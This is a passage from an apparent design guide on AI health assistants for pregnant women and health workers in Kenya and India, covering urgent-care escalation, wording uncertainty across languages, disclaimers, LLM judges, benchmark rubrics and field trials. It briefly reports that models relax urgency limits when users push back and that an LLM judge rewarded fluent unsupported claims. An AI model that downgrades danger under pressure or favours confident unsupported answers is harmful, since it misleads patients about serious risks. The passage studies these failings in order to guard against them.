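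Ramaswamy and colleagues found that mentioning problems with insurance, transport or work had no significant effect on the urgency ChatGPT Health recommended. That is the right result, because a lack of transport doesn't make an illness milder. But the test scored only urgency, so it doesn't show whether the advice helped people overcome these problems.

Health workers already learn to deal with both. A course on OppiaMobile, a training platform, teaches them to explain why a child needs hospital and get the mother's agreement. If she seems unwilling, they should find out why. She may fear that her child will die there, have nobody to look after her other children, be needed on the farm, risk losing her job, or lack money for transport. They should then calm her fears and help solve the problem. In WHO and UNICEF's *Caring for the Sick Child in the Community* (2014), a health worker begins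 a boy's treatment, writes a referral note and walks with his mother to the road to help find a ride.

An assistant can ask what is keeping the user from reaching care and connect her to help that the deployer has arranged beforehand. Jacaranda Health's *Faith's Story* explains that Jacaranda works with the emergency transport company Rescue.co in Kakamega County. *Narratives of Women Using a 24-Hour Ride-Hailing Transport System* describes a service in western Kenya that combined text messages with rides for mothers. *Designing and Implementing an Innovative SMS-based alert system (RapidSMS-MCH) to monitor pregnancy* reports that in Rwanda, a community health worker's danger-sign alert brings immediate advice, and the system forwards ambulance requests to the nearest ambulance point.

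Permission is harder to arrange than transport. If a woman's husband or father-in-law decides whether she may leave, she could show him a message stating that she needs care urgently, but not why. A nurse could also offer to speak to him. The assistant should ask the woman first, because involving him could be dangerous if he is violent.

### A rule that does both

The level of urgency should depend on the symptoms, and the plan for getting care on the person's circumstances. A specification could put this as follows:

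1. After you have told someone to seek urgent care, don't lower the urgency because they say the symptom is mild, has stopped, is common or has happened before. Lower it only if a new fact changes the result under the danger-sign rules. For signs on the "clinician only" list, never lower it yourself.
2. Acknowledge what they said, repeat the instruction with one reason, and ask, "Is anything stopping you from going now?"
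3. If there is an obstacle, keep the urgency and change the plan. Offer the help listed for transport, money, childcare, fear or permission. Never say that it is safe to wait.
4. If they still can't leave, say that waiting is dangerous. Give the approved first aid for this danger sign, ask for the earliest time they can go, and alert a nurse.
5. Keep the concern open until someone confirms that the patient has received care or a clinician closes it. "Okay", "thanks" and silence do not close it.

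The router should enforce the limits on when the assistant can lower the urgency or close the concern, because models relax these limits when users push back. The other requirements can go in the prompt and in template replies.

First-aid instructions should suit the user's training and equipment. The prompt for *MAM-AI* (2026), an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, requires immediate safety guidance in every emergency as well as advice to refer the patient urgently. Its users have training and some equipment. For a mother at home, clinicians should write a much shorter list of steps that need neither.

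For the woman bleeding at 18 weeks with no way to travel, a reply might read: "Even light bleeding at 18 weeks needs a check at the hospital now. I understand there is no bus tonight. Call this driver. The programme will pay him. If he doesn't answer, ask a neighbour to take you. Can you leave now?" The reply must not promise payment unless the programme will pay. If the programme has no driver, the reply should name the community health worker or the nearest place that is open.

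The assistant should not keep repeating the instruction to seek care. A real user may stop reading after two turns, even though a simulated user in a test may keep arguing for seven. An adult who understands the danger can decide not to go. If she does, the assistant should tell her which changes would make the danger greater, tell her that she can still go at any time, and leave the concern open for a nurse to follow up.

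### When no human answers

Helpdesk staff may be busy or ill, so the specification must also cover what happens if nobody responds to a case. A wait like ASHABot's 59 hours would be too long in an emergency, so the emergency template should never tell the user to wait for a call.

Jacaranda's directors described an earlier solution in an interview on Dimagi's podcast. If a woman wrote about a danger sign at night and the software interpreted her message with at least 90% confidence, it sent an automatic reply and then asked whether this had answered her question. If she said no, she went to the top of the nurses' list. This is better than sending no reply, but a woman may answer "yes" and stay at home, or be too ill to answer. "Are you on your way?" would be a better question, and she should move up the list if she says no or doesn't answer.

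The deployer should set a time limit for each danger sign. For heavy bleeding, the software might alert a second nurse after five minutes and a supervisor after ten. These times are only examples, and the deployer should check them against how quickly its staff respond. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, the report of the PROMPTS trial by Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), describes a response within one minute for high-priority messages, while Jacaranda's own *Helpdesk Stories* mentions a call within an hour.

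If no nurse has answered within the time limit, the software should tell the user, "No nurse has answered yet. Don't wait for one. Go to the hospital now." If she can't read, the message should be a recorded call. If she has agreed in advance, the software can also contact a relative or her community health worker.

The next shift should begin with the concerns still open. On a shared phone, the follow-up message can be as neutral as "Did you get to the clinic?" If nobody replies, a nurse should call. Jacaranda's staff call two days after treatment, but a woman who may not have left home needs a call much sooner.

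A deployer with no night staff can still send templates, list places that are open and follow up automatically in the morning. It should tell users in the welcome message that nobody will call them at night. Before launch, it should have someone ring every emergency number in the templates at two in the morning, from a village the programme serves, to check that someone answers.

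## How should the assistant say that it does not know?

Most messages are not emergencies, and the assistant will have only part of an answer to many of them. ASHABot gave the same reply, "I don't know", to every question it couldn't answer, including those its software had transcribed wrongly. A health worker who got this reply could not tell whether to repeat her question, ask somebody else or stop looking, unless she spotted a mistake in the transcript.

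### Three kinds of not knowing

The assistant may lack an answer because its approved documents don't cover the question, because research hasn't settled it, or because someone has to examine the patient. The user should do something different in each case, so each needs its own wording. The replies in this table are invented.

| Why there is no answer | Question | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| No approved source | "Can I take this new iron syrup?" | "My documents don't mention this syrup. Show the bottle to the nurse before you take any." |
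| Unsettled evidence | "Will eating dates make my labour easier?" | "Doctors aren't sure. Small studies suggest it may help a little. A few dates a day are fine for most women, but ask the nurse first if you have diabetes." |
| Needs an examination | "My baby has a bad cough. Is it pneumonia?" | "I can't tell from a message. A health worker can, by counting his breaths and looking at his chest. Take him today. If he is struggling to breathe or can't drink, go now." |

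If the assistant says "doctors aren't sure" about the syrup, the woman may stop looking for an answer that the nurse could give her. If it sends her to the clinic to ask about dates, she may lose a day's pay and come home without an answer.

The software needs a different way to recognise each case. If a search of the documents finds nothing relevant, there is no approved source. If it finds passages, the prompt should tell the model to check whether they answer the question. Experts should mark unsettled topics in the documents beforehand, because the model may mistake a conflict caused by an outdated leaflet for a scientific dispute. They can also list the symptoms that need an examination alongside the danger signs.

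Sometimes the assistant doesn't know the user's language well enough. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) finds that models claim to support languages whose text they can't reliably identify, and argues that they should openly decline such languages. The message "I don't understand Fulfulde well enough to give health advice" only helps a user if she hears it in Fulfulde, so a native speaker should record it before launch.

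### Models sound surer than they should

A deployer could replace these rules with the model's own statements of how sure it is if the model were well calibrated, meaning that it was right about 80% of the time when it sounded 80% sure.

Part of the training discourages an assistant from saying that it does not know. Developers ask people to compare pairs of replies, train a reward model to predict which ones people prefer, and use its scores to train the language model. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that people tended to reject replies that hedged. One reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86, so a language model trained on its scores would learn to avoid hedging. A test that counts every "I don't know" as a failure would also push developers to build models that avoid saying it.

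Models will hedge if instructed to, but their hedges often don't match how likely they are to be right. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated by default and improved only with explicit prompting or further training. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 open models in seven languages, including Hindi, and found the best calibration in English. Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage worked worst. Some models gave less than 25% confidence to an answer they had chosen from four options, although a random guess would have a 25% chance of being right.

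In open-ended answers, the confidence the models expressed through hedges differed from their accuracy by about 49 percentage points on average. These were small and medium-sized models, and calibration improved with size, so the strongest current models may do much better. Even so, a deployer should not rely on a model saying "I'm fairly sure" to decide whether a patient gets an answer or a warning.

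### The same phrase in different languages

Overconfidence does harm when people act on it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured both overconfidence and people's reliance on it. The researchers first gave GPT-4o and two Llama models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, and told them to include a phrase showing how certain they were. People who reported advanced proficiency in each language rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and software trained on their ratings rated those from the Llama models. The researchers then counted how many answers with strong phrases were wrong.

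To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person was given 30 hard trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The researchers left Mandarin out of this part because the models hardly ever hedged in it.

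| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Confident phrases that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Estimated share of confident answers both wrong and relied on | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row multiplies the first two. In Mandarin, 18% of GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong.

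Translating a hedge is risky because a phrase like "I think" gives little warning in a language where it is ordinary politeness. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but the same people who took an English hedge as a reason to look up the answer were more willing to ignore a Japanese one.

None of these languages is low-resource, and the participants were fluent bilinguals answering trivia at no risk to themselves, so the figures can't predict how a Hausa speaker would interpret a hedged answer about her child's fever. The study is still a good reason to test phrases in each language instead of translating them from English. It also suggests that weaker models are more dangerous outside English. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, sounded confident, it was wrong 38% of the time in English and 77% in German. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a programme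 that runs a small model on its own servers may face a similar gap.

There is a little evidence on Hindi. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers how confident an AI seemed when it used particular phrases. Hindi and Italian speakers heard more confidence in the weakest hedges than English, French, German, Japanese or Chinese speakers did. Hindi speakers also gave the widest ranges, 29 percentage points on average compared with 23 for English speakers, so they found the phrases vaguer.

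Only seven Hindi raters remained after the researchers removed people who failed attention checks. One check excluded anyone who rated a weak hedge above 60% confidence. Some of those people may have been careless, but others may have heard the hedge as confident, which is what the study was meant to measure. The true difference between Hindi and English could therefore be larger than the published one.

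A deployer can run a simpler test. Staff could play a reply containing "shayad" (perhaps) to 20 or 30 users and ask, "What would you do now?" If most would stay at home when they should seek care, the wording has failed.

### Words, numbers and pictures

Even within one language, people disagree widely about what probability words mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also take the same phrase to mean a higher chance when it describes the more serious of two equally common illnesses.

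*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found that, on average, people took "rare" to mean about 10%. In European drug leaflets it means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so patients may think a side effect is at least a hundred times as likely as it is. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten trials of written health information and found that words made side effects seem likelier than numbers did. An assistant that calls a contraceptive's side effect "rare" may therefore put a woman off a method that would suit her.

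Numbers are more precise than words, and most participants preferred them in 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues examined. But all 33 studies were in English, and nearly all came from Britain, the United States and Australia. Someone who left school at nine may find a percentage harder to understand than a word. *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients* cites evidence that women with low literacy are more likely to overestimate their risk of breast cancer, but this doesn't show which format would help them.

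*Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* reports that people understand counts such as "5 out of 100" more easily than other numerical forms, especially when the numbers are round and every comparison uses the same total. *Beyond Fracture Probability* describes a common mistake in which people notice the first number and ignore the second. Someone who hears "1 in 10" and then "5 in 100" may think the second risk is greater, although it is half as large. Using the same total helps to avoid this mistake, so the assistant should say "10 in 100" and "5 in 100".

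On a voice call, the listener has to remember both numbers, so one comparison per reply is probably enough. On WhatsApp, the assistant could send a picture of 100 women with five of them coloured red. Such pictures need explaining, because how well people understand them can depend on how much instruction they get and what they already know. A voice note could say, "Each figure is one woman. The five red ones had this problem." Before relying on the pictures, staff should check that users can say which of two shows the greater danger.

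Any number the assistant gives should come from an approved document and describe the illness or treatment. "I am 70% sure" describes the model's own confidence, and Terranova and colleagues' results suggest that the figure would mean little. Many replies need no number. If the deployer has already decided that a 5% risk justifies a visit today, the user mainly needs to know that she should go and why.

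### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

Many chatbots express uncertainty only through a standing disclaimer, the same line under every answer. Deployers can't count on the model to supply one. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) analysed 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. Only 11% of the answers included a statement that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice, but the rate was 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus and under 2% for 21 of the other models. A deployer who switches models could therefore add or remove the warning unintentionally.

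The lost disclaimers may not have helped much. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chats about common symptoms. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative, and disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether they would seek a second opinion. In one chat, the chatbot gave wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision, and 41 of the 115 participants judged the advice accurate. The chats didn't vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, and no clinician checked the advice, so these results are only suggestive.

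A warning could also backfire. In a small survey of mostly well-educated people, some took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more (Todkar, 2026, *The Transparency Trap*).

A fuller warning lowers trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. The comparison group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below sample health chats. The other four groups first read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example conversation. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how language models work.

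People who read the cards rated their trust at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 in the group that saw only the short line. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones, while explaining how the models work made no clear difference. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. People who read them rated this confidence at 3.85 and the other group rated it at 3.97, a difference that could be due to chance. Many wrote that they would now check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

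Without the cards, the participants who knew least about AI trusted it most. The cards reduced their trust more than other participants', but only participants who already understood AI well became more confident about when to use it. Participants who disliked thinking through complicated problems became less confident.

These participants differed greatly from the users of a rural health line. They lived in the United States and took paid surveys online, and 55% had at least a bachelor's degree. They could read a series of cards and had search engines as an alternative. A woman with no other source of advice might respond to the same warning by ignoring good advice, or by following all of it as before. Every group in the study also saw some warning, so the study can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect by itself.

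Telling people to be sceptical also seems unreliable. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, an instruction to distrust and check each piece of AI advice improved people's performance in only one of four experiments. The deployer should still say in the welcome message that the assistant can be wrong, but shouldn't rely on this to protect users from any particular wrong answer.

### Four replies to one question

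Suppose the woman in her eighth month asks whether her headache is dangerous. These four invented replies express uncertainty in different ways.

| Type of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "Headaches are common in pregnancy. Rest and drink water. AI can make mistakes." |
| Hedge | "It is probably nothing serious, but it could possibly be high blood pressure." |
| Plain "I don't know" | "I don't know." |
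| Ignorance with a next step | "I can't tell from a message whether this headache is dangerous. Most are not, but a few are a sign of high blood pressure. A nurse can find out by measuring yours. Go today. If your sight is blurred or your face is swollen, go now." |

She can't tell from the disclaimer which part of the answer might be wrong, and she would see the same line below advice on bathing. The hedge does mention the danger, but she still has to decide what "possibly" means and whether to travel. If she is hoping to stay at home, she may remember only "probably nothing serious". "I don't know" is true, but she could take it to mean that nobody knows.

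Studies of doctors support the fourth reply, with some reservations. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a review, found that a bare statement such as "We don't know what's going on" made some patients afraid or frustrated. When the doctor listed possible causes, patients thought the doctor more competent and were more likely to follow the treatment. Patients were also frustrated when their symptoms remained unexplained and the doctor didn't address the uncertainty. *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* adds that patients left without an explanation may imagine something worse than the truth.

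Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, showed 111 British adults two videos of the same consultation. The doctor was open about being uncertain in one video and didn't mention it in the other. About 64% preferred the open version, including 39 of the 57 people who watched a consultation about a headache. The open version raised worry by about one point on a ten-point scale and had no clear effect on trust.

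It also had no clear effect on whether people said they would come back if the symptoms persisted or got worse, so admitting uncertainty may not be enough to make someone act. The last sentence of the fourth reply does what doctors call safety-netting, which is telling patients which changes mean they should come back. The participants were judging a human doctor, and three-quarters of them had been to university. Cox and colleagues also cite a study of children's care in which openly expressed uncertainty lowered trust, so the effect may depend on the setting and the wording.

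*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) studied people more like the users of these assistants. The researchers interviewed 200 adults in Bangalore, about half of whom had no education beyond grade 12. They showed them pairs of chats, which they read aloud to anyone who preferred to listen. In each pair, one chatbot followed medical guidelines and the other offered an unnecessary antibiotic, diarrhoea medicine or injection, as many local clinics do. Most of the first 100 people preferred the unnecessary treatment. The researchers then added a short reason to the guideline advice, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. Another 100 people saw this version and preferred the correct advice more often than the first 100 had, in both education groups.

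The chatbots in that study never said "I don't know", but a user who expects a tablet may find that answer as disappointing as advice to rest. A short reason could help here too, such as "A nurse can find out by measuring yours", which tells the woman why the assistant can't answer and what she will gain from the journey.

### The case against frequent hedging

If a deployer tells the assistant to hedge whenever it could be wrong, it will hedge every reply, and users won't be able to tell which replies most need checking. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 replies are wrong. If the assistant hedges all 1,000, a hedged reply has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as any other. If it hedges only 150, including 70 of the wrong ones, a hedged reply has a 47% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one about 3.5%, which gives users a reason to check the hedged replies.

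Selective hedging also carries a risk, because people take an unhedged reply as a sign of confidence. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements even more than on confident phrases. If the assistant hedges the wrong 150 replies, users will find the errors in its unhedged replies more convincing.

A hedge is also less useful to someone who can't check the answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people often used marks of uncertainty to decide where to check an answer, not to judge how reliable it was. A health worker with a handbook or a supervisor can check, but a mother alone at night may have no way to, so the assistant should tell her what is safe to do until she can.

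Encouraging a model to admit ignorance can also make it withhold answers it could have given. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested this with solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. When the prompt warned that some problems might have no solution, models adapted to French or Greek gave up more often in that language, on solvable problems as well as unsolvable ones. Medicine is very different from mathematics, but a health assistant could fail in the same way, and each unnecessary "I don't know" may mean that someone has to travel for an answer or go without one.

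If the software uses a confidence score to decide when to hand a question to a person, the cut-off needs checking in each language. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), a study of text classification, recommends a separate cut-off for each language because a single one hides poor performance in some languages. When the system defers too often in one language, the study advises collecting more data in that language instead of lowering the standard.

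Urgent instructions should contain no hedges at all. The assistant may be unsure why a woman is bleeding and still be sure that she needs a hospital. "You may want to consider seeking care" turns doubt about the cause into doubt about the action. The specification could say:

- State uncertainty once, next to the point it concerns, and say who or what could resolve it.
- Don't hedge facts that the approved documents state plainly.
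- Never hedge an instruction to seek urgent care. Say "I don't know the cause, but you need to go now."

Staff can count "I don't know" replies by language and by cause. Missing documents, unsettled evidence, the need for an examination and misheard speech each need a different fix, and a single total would not show which fix the programme needs.

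## How can these behaviours be tested, and do the assistants help?

A fall in "I don't know" replies could mean that the approved documents have improved or that the assistant has started answering questions they don't cover. Somebody has to check the replies to find out which. Deployers can test an assistant with anything from a spreadsheet of test messages to a randomised trial. The simpler tests take minutes and catch mistakes that somebody has already thought of. A trial can take a year or more, but it can show whether the assistant leaves people better off.

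### Labelled cases

A labelled case pairs a message with the response that experts want, as with the patient profiles in MATRI's triage test. Some tests instead have simulated users hold a whole conversation with the assistant, as in *SIM-UT*.

Labelled cases work best for behaviour with a clear right answer, such as whether the assistant sent the emergency template or named a dose. Software can rerun them after every change to the prompt, the router or the model. But they can't reveal problems the set doesn't cover, and a small set is weak evidence even if the assistant gets every case right. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is below 5% only when *p* is above roughly 3/*n*. After 300 cases without an error, a deployer can be fairly confident that the error rate on similar cases is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

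A good score for one component doesn't guarantee better replies. Jha and colleagues compared two programs that re-sort the passages MATRI finds. The first ten results contained an average of 48% of the useful passages with a general-purpose program and 43% with one trained on biomedical text. The developers chose the biomedical program because replies based on its results scored slightly better for correctness and completeness. The differences in reply scores could be due to chance, so the choice is debatable, but the developers were right to assess the replies as well.

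### LLM judges

Clinicians take a long time to grade finished replies, so Jha and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare four versions of MATRI on 781 real questions, more than 3,000 replies in all. They chose Google's Gemini Pro because the replies came from OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and a model may score its own writing too highly. The judge scored each reply from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on 13 criteria, including correctness, handling of emergencies and use of "I don't know".

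An early version of this judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It gave lower scores to replies that admitted uncertainty and higher scores to fluent but unsupported claims. It also marked advice from Indian guidelines as wrong. A deployer who used it to choose between two prompts might have picked the one that produced more unsupported claims, and might then have changed sound local advice because the judge had marked it wrong.

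To fix the judge, Jha and colleagues showed it the passages that MATRI had retrieved and told it to check each claim against them instead of relying on its own knowledge. They report that this brought the judge much closer to what the experts wanted, but their later figures use different measures and can't be compared with the 68.3%.

For the later check, three maternal-health experts rated 59 replies between them. The main measure was weighted kappa:

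weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two scores. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table also gives the average gap in points on the three-point scale.

| | Kappa, judge and experts | Kappa, between experts | Average gap, judge and experts | Average gap, between experts |
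|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Communication | 0.045 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Translation and cultural fit | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The judge's scores are usually close to the experts', as Jha and colleagues conclude from the average gaps, but small gaps are easy to achieve when most replies are good. Suppose experts give 90 of 100 replies a 1 and the other ten a 3. A judge that gave every reply a 1 would be off by only 0.2 points on average, closer than MATRI's judge came, yet it would miss every bad reply and its kappa would be 0. The kappa of 0.31 for correctness is therefore the more useful figure. It suggests that the judge can help to compare versions but shouldn't approve individual replies.

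None of the three measures covers the use of "I don't know", one of the faults that prompted the repair. A deployer could test this by writing pairs of replies to the same question, one fluent but unsupported and the other an honest "I don't know" with a next step, and counting how often the judge prefers the honest one. The deployer should repeat the test in every language and whenever it changes the judge.

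Even with the repair, a judge that compares claims with the retrieved passages may approve a wrong answer if the passages are out of date. The judge also did not compare the four versions of MATRI on equal terms, because two of them retrieved nothing and it had no passages to check their claims against.

The judge's scores for the two versions with retrieval should also be read with care, because they differ by more than the safety triage can explain. The version with triage scored better on average for correctness (1.39 against 1.57) and for use of "I don't know" (1.23 against 1.42). But the triage replaced only 17 of the 781 replies with templates. Even if all 17 had gone from the worst score to the best, either average would have improved by only 0.04. Something else must have differed between the two versions, or the judge's scores must vary from one run to the next. Grading the same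 replies twice would show how much of the difference is noise.

### When the marking scheme assumes another country

A judge that follows its instructions perfectly can also be wrong if the instructions don't suit the users. HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria worth between −10 and +10 points, and an automated grader checks the reply against each criterion.

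*Beyond the Rubric* used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, the Myna Mahila Foundation's WhatsApp chatbot for women in Mumbai. From a selection of 637 conversations about sexual and reproductive health, the chatbot received the 330 that consisted of a single question. It answered 244 and could not respond to the other 86, mainly because they mentioned places its documents don't cover, such as Egypt or Germany, or asked for specialist details such as diagnostic codes. The grader gave the 244 answers consistently low scores, although local health professionals had rated several of them highly.

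| Subject | Myna Bolo's answer | What the rubric required |
|---|---|---|
| Is it legal to breastfeed in public? | No Indian law forbids it; a shawl gives privacy | Legal protections in the United States, and how laws vary between countries |
| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Local low-mercury fish such as rohu and katla, well cooked | A list of fish sold mainly in the United States |
| What does an IUD (contraceptive coil) cost? | Free in government hospitals; 150–300 rupees for the device at a pharmacy | American insurance cover, and a price range in dollars |
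| What does IVF cost? | Indian prices in rupees, which vary by city and clinic | Estimates in dollars for several world regions |

The rubrics make more sense for a global assistant. The woman who asked about breastfeeding did not name a country, so such an assistant would have reason to mention that laws differ. When a chatbot serves one city, its users' country is already known, and a paragraph about American law would only confuse them.

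Some of the low scores may have been fair. One question came from a 28-year-old who had given birth two weeks earlier, felt depressed, cried every day and wanted medicine or a home remedy. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and a visit to a doctor. The rubric called for the names of antidepressants. *Beyond the Rubric* reasonably objects that a chatbot shouldn't suggest prescription drugs without a consultation. But herbal tea and warm milk are poor suggestions for possible postpartum depression. A better reply would tell her that effective treatment exists and where to get it, and ask whether she has thought of harming herself or the baby.

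Another question read "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" The chatbot answered as if 48 meant hours, but the rubric was written as if it were the woman's age. Either could be right, so the best reply would have given the danger signs and asked which she meant.

*Beyond the Rubric* doesn't report how many of the low scores came from mismatches like these, and two of its authors chose the examples. It shows that a foreign rubric can penalise good local answers, but not that Myna Bolo's answers were good overall. The test was also in English, but the chatbot's users often write Hindi in Latin letters, so the test left out much of what makes their messages hard to understand.

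The paper suggests keeping HealthBench as a base and adding checks for each region, each with a date. To do this, a deployer could list the criteria that depend on law, food, prices or available drugs and have local staff rewrite them. A more ambitious option is a benchmark that the community builds itself.

### Clinician review

Clinicians can notice problems that no rubric anticipated, such as advice that is correct but unsafe for a woman with anaemia. MATRI's experts began with four broad scores, but they kept commenting on problems that the scores didn't capture. The developers then split the scores into the judge's 13 criteria, which overlapped too much. They settled on six scores and two sets of categories, which the experts applied to 100 replies.

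One set of categories describes how the assistant declined or deferred. A reply might correctly refuse and give a helpful next step, refuse without a clear next step, or answer when it should have refused or escalated. A deployer can act on these labels more easily than on an average score of 1.4, because each failure needs a different fix. The deployer would improve the wording if a refusal lacked a clear next step, and add a rule if the assistant answered when it should have escalated.

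Clinicians also disagree with one another. Kappa for correctness ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 across pairs of MATRI's experts. Two clinicians should therefore label each important case separately, with a third to settle disagreements. If they often disagree about the same kind of message, the specification probably needs a clearer rule for it.

When pairs of experts rated communication, their agreement was close to chance (kappa −0.04 to 0.19). Nurses and doctors may not be the right people to judge whether a reply is easy to follow. A better test is to ask someone who left school at age ten what she would do next after receiving the reply.

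### Studies with real users

Testing an assistant with users can give very different results from testing it alone. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in Britain. Doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out, and participants had to work out what was wrong and where to seek care. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they liked, usually a search engine.

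Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the condition 95% of the time when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models identified it less than 35% of the time, while the control group did so more than 40% of the time. The models alone recommended the right action, such as calling a doctor, in about 56% of cases. People using them chose it in about 44%, no better than the control group.

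Bean and colleagues found that users often didn't know which facts to give and struggled to separate good advice from bad in the same reply, and that small differences in wording changed the answers. In one scenario, two people described the headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light caused by a type of stroke. One wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and she was told she needed immediate care. The other wrote "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

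The fall from 95% to 35% shows how much accuracy can be lost in conversation. But for a health line, recommending the right action matters more than naming the disease, and the models got the action wrong in about 44% of cases even without a user involved, which better conversations would not have fixed. The models date from late 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions and grading urgency. The participants were also acting out an illness. Real patients know their own bodies and have more reason to persist, but they may also be frightened, and they don't have a complete list of their symptoms to work from.

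A deployer in Rajasthan or Kano could run a small version of this experiment. Staff would play each participant a recorded scenario in her own language, let her ask the assistant about it in her own words, and then ask what she would do. A second group would decide without the assistant. Staff would also give the assistant the full scenario directly. If it answers correctly but users still choose wrongly, the problem is the questions it asks or the way it words its replies, and a better medical model won't help much.

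### Monitoring in use

The logs of a live service contain situations that test designers did not anticipate. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analyses 15,555 real health conversations with ChatGPT from four countries in the Global South. The researchers scored the responses in isolation and rated about one in five as high-risk. The share was 8–12% for general health information and 33–48% for questions about symptoms or managing a condition. In every country, more than half of the users received at least one high-risk response.

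These figures come from a general chatbot, not from a health programme's assistant with its own rules. Scoring a response in isolation also ignores the rest of the conversation, which might have corrected the problem or made it worse. The difference between types of question is still useful for planning, because a reviewer with time for 100 conversations will find more problems in those about symptoms than in those about diet. The deployer also needs a random sample, as it does for triage.

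Many deployers mainly track whether the service is running. *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026) describes the Health Score that Jacaranda Health uses for PROMPTS in four African countries. The score includes how long enrolment takes and the shares of women who consent, outgoing messages that arrive, and incoming messages that the helpdesk resolves. Jacaranda used measures like these to catch problems in Ghana. They matter for safety because an emergency reply is useless if it never arrives. But a message can count as resolved even if the helpdesk's answer was wrong, so deployers also need to check the content of the replies.

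MATRI's team reviews conversations every week for missed emergencies, unnecessary escalations, lost context and slow replies. Jha and colleagues use this review to find recurring faults, but they don't estimate how often the assistant is safe from it because clinicians haven't confirmed the labels. An estimate would require clinicians to grade a random sample, with its size set using the 3/*n* rule. If they read 300 replies and found no serious error, the true rate could still be close to 1%. At 15,000 questions a day, the volume NPR reports for PROMPTS, that could mean up to 150 serious errors daily.

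### What the PROMPTS trial found

Reading replies can show that the advice is sound, but not whether anyone acted on it or would have done worse without it, which a randomised trial can test. Vatsa and colleagues tested the PROMPTS service in 40 Kenyan health facilities with 6,139 pregnant women. They randomised whole facilities because women join the service at a facility. Staff at half of the facilities invited women to enrol. Interviewers phoned the women in the trial late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth.

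The researchers combined the answers into six indices, measured in standard deviations. An effect of 0.08 would move a typical woman from the middle of the comparison group to about its 53rd percentile.

| Domain | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Example: PROMPTS facilities v. comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) | Questions on danger signs in pregnancy answered correctly: 71% v. 67% |
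| Preparation for birth | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | Preparations made: 1.49 v. 1.33 |
| Routine care | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.11) | Mothers with the recommended number of postnatal visits: 48% v. 41% |
| Newborn care | 0.09 (0.07 to 0.12) | Mothers who often talked or sang to the baby: 88% v. 82% |
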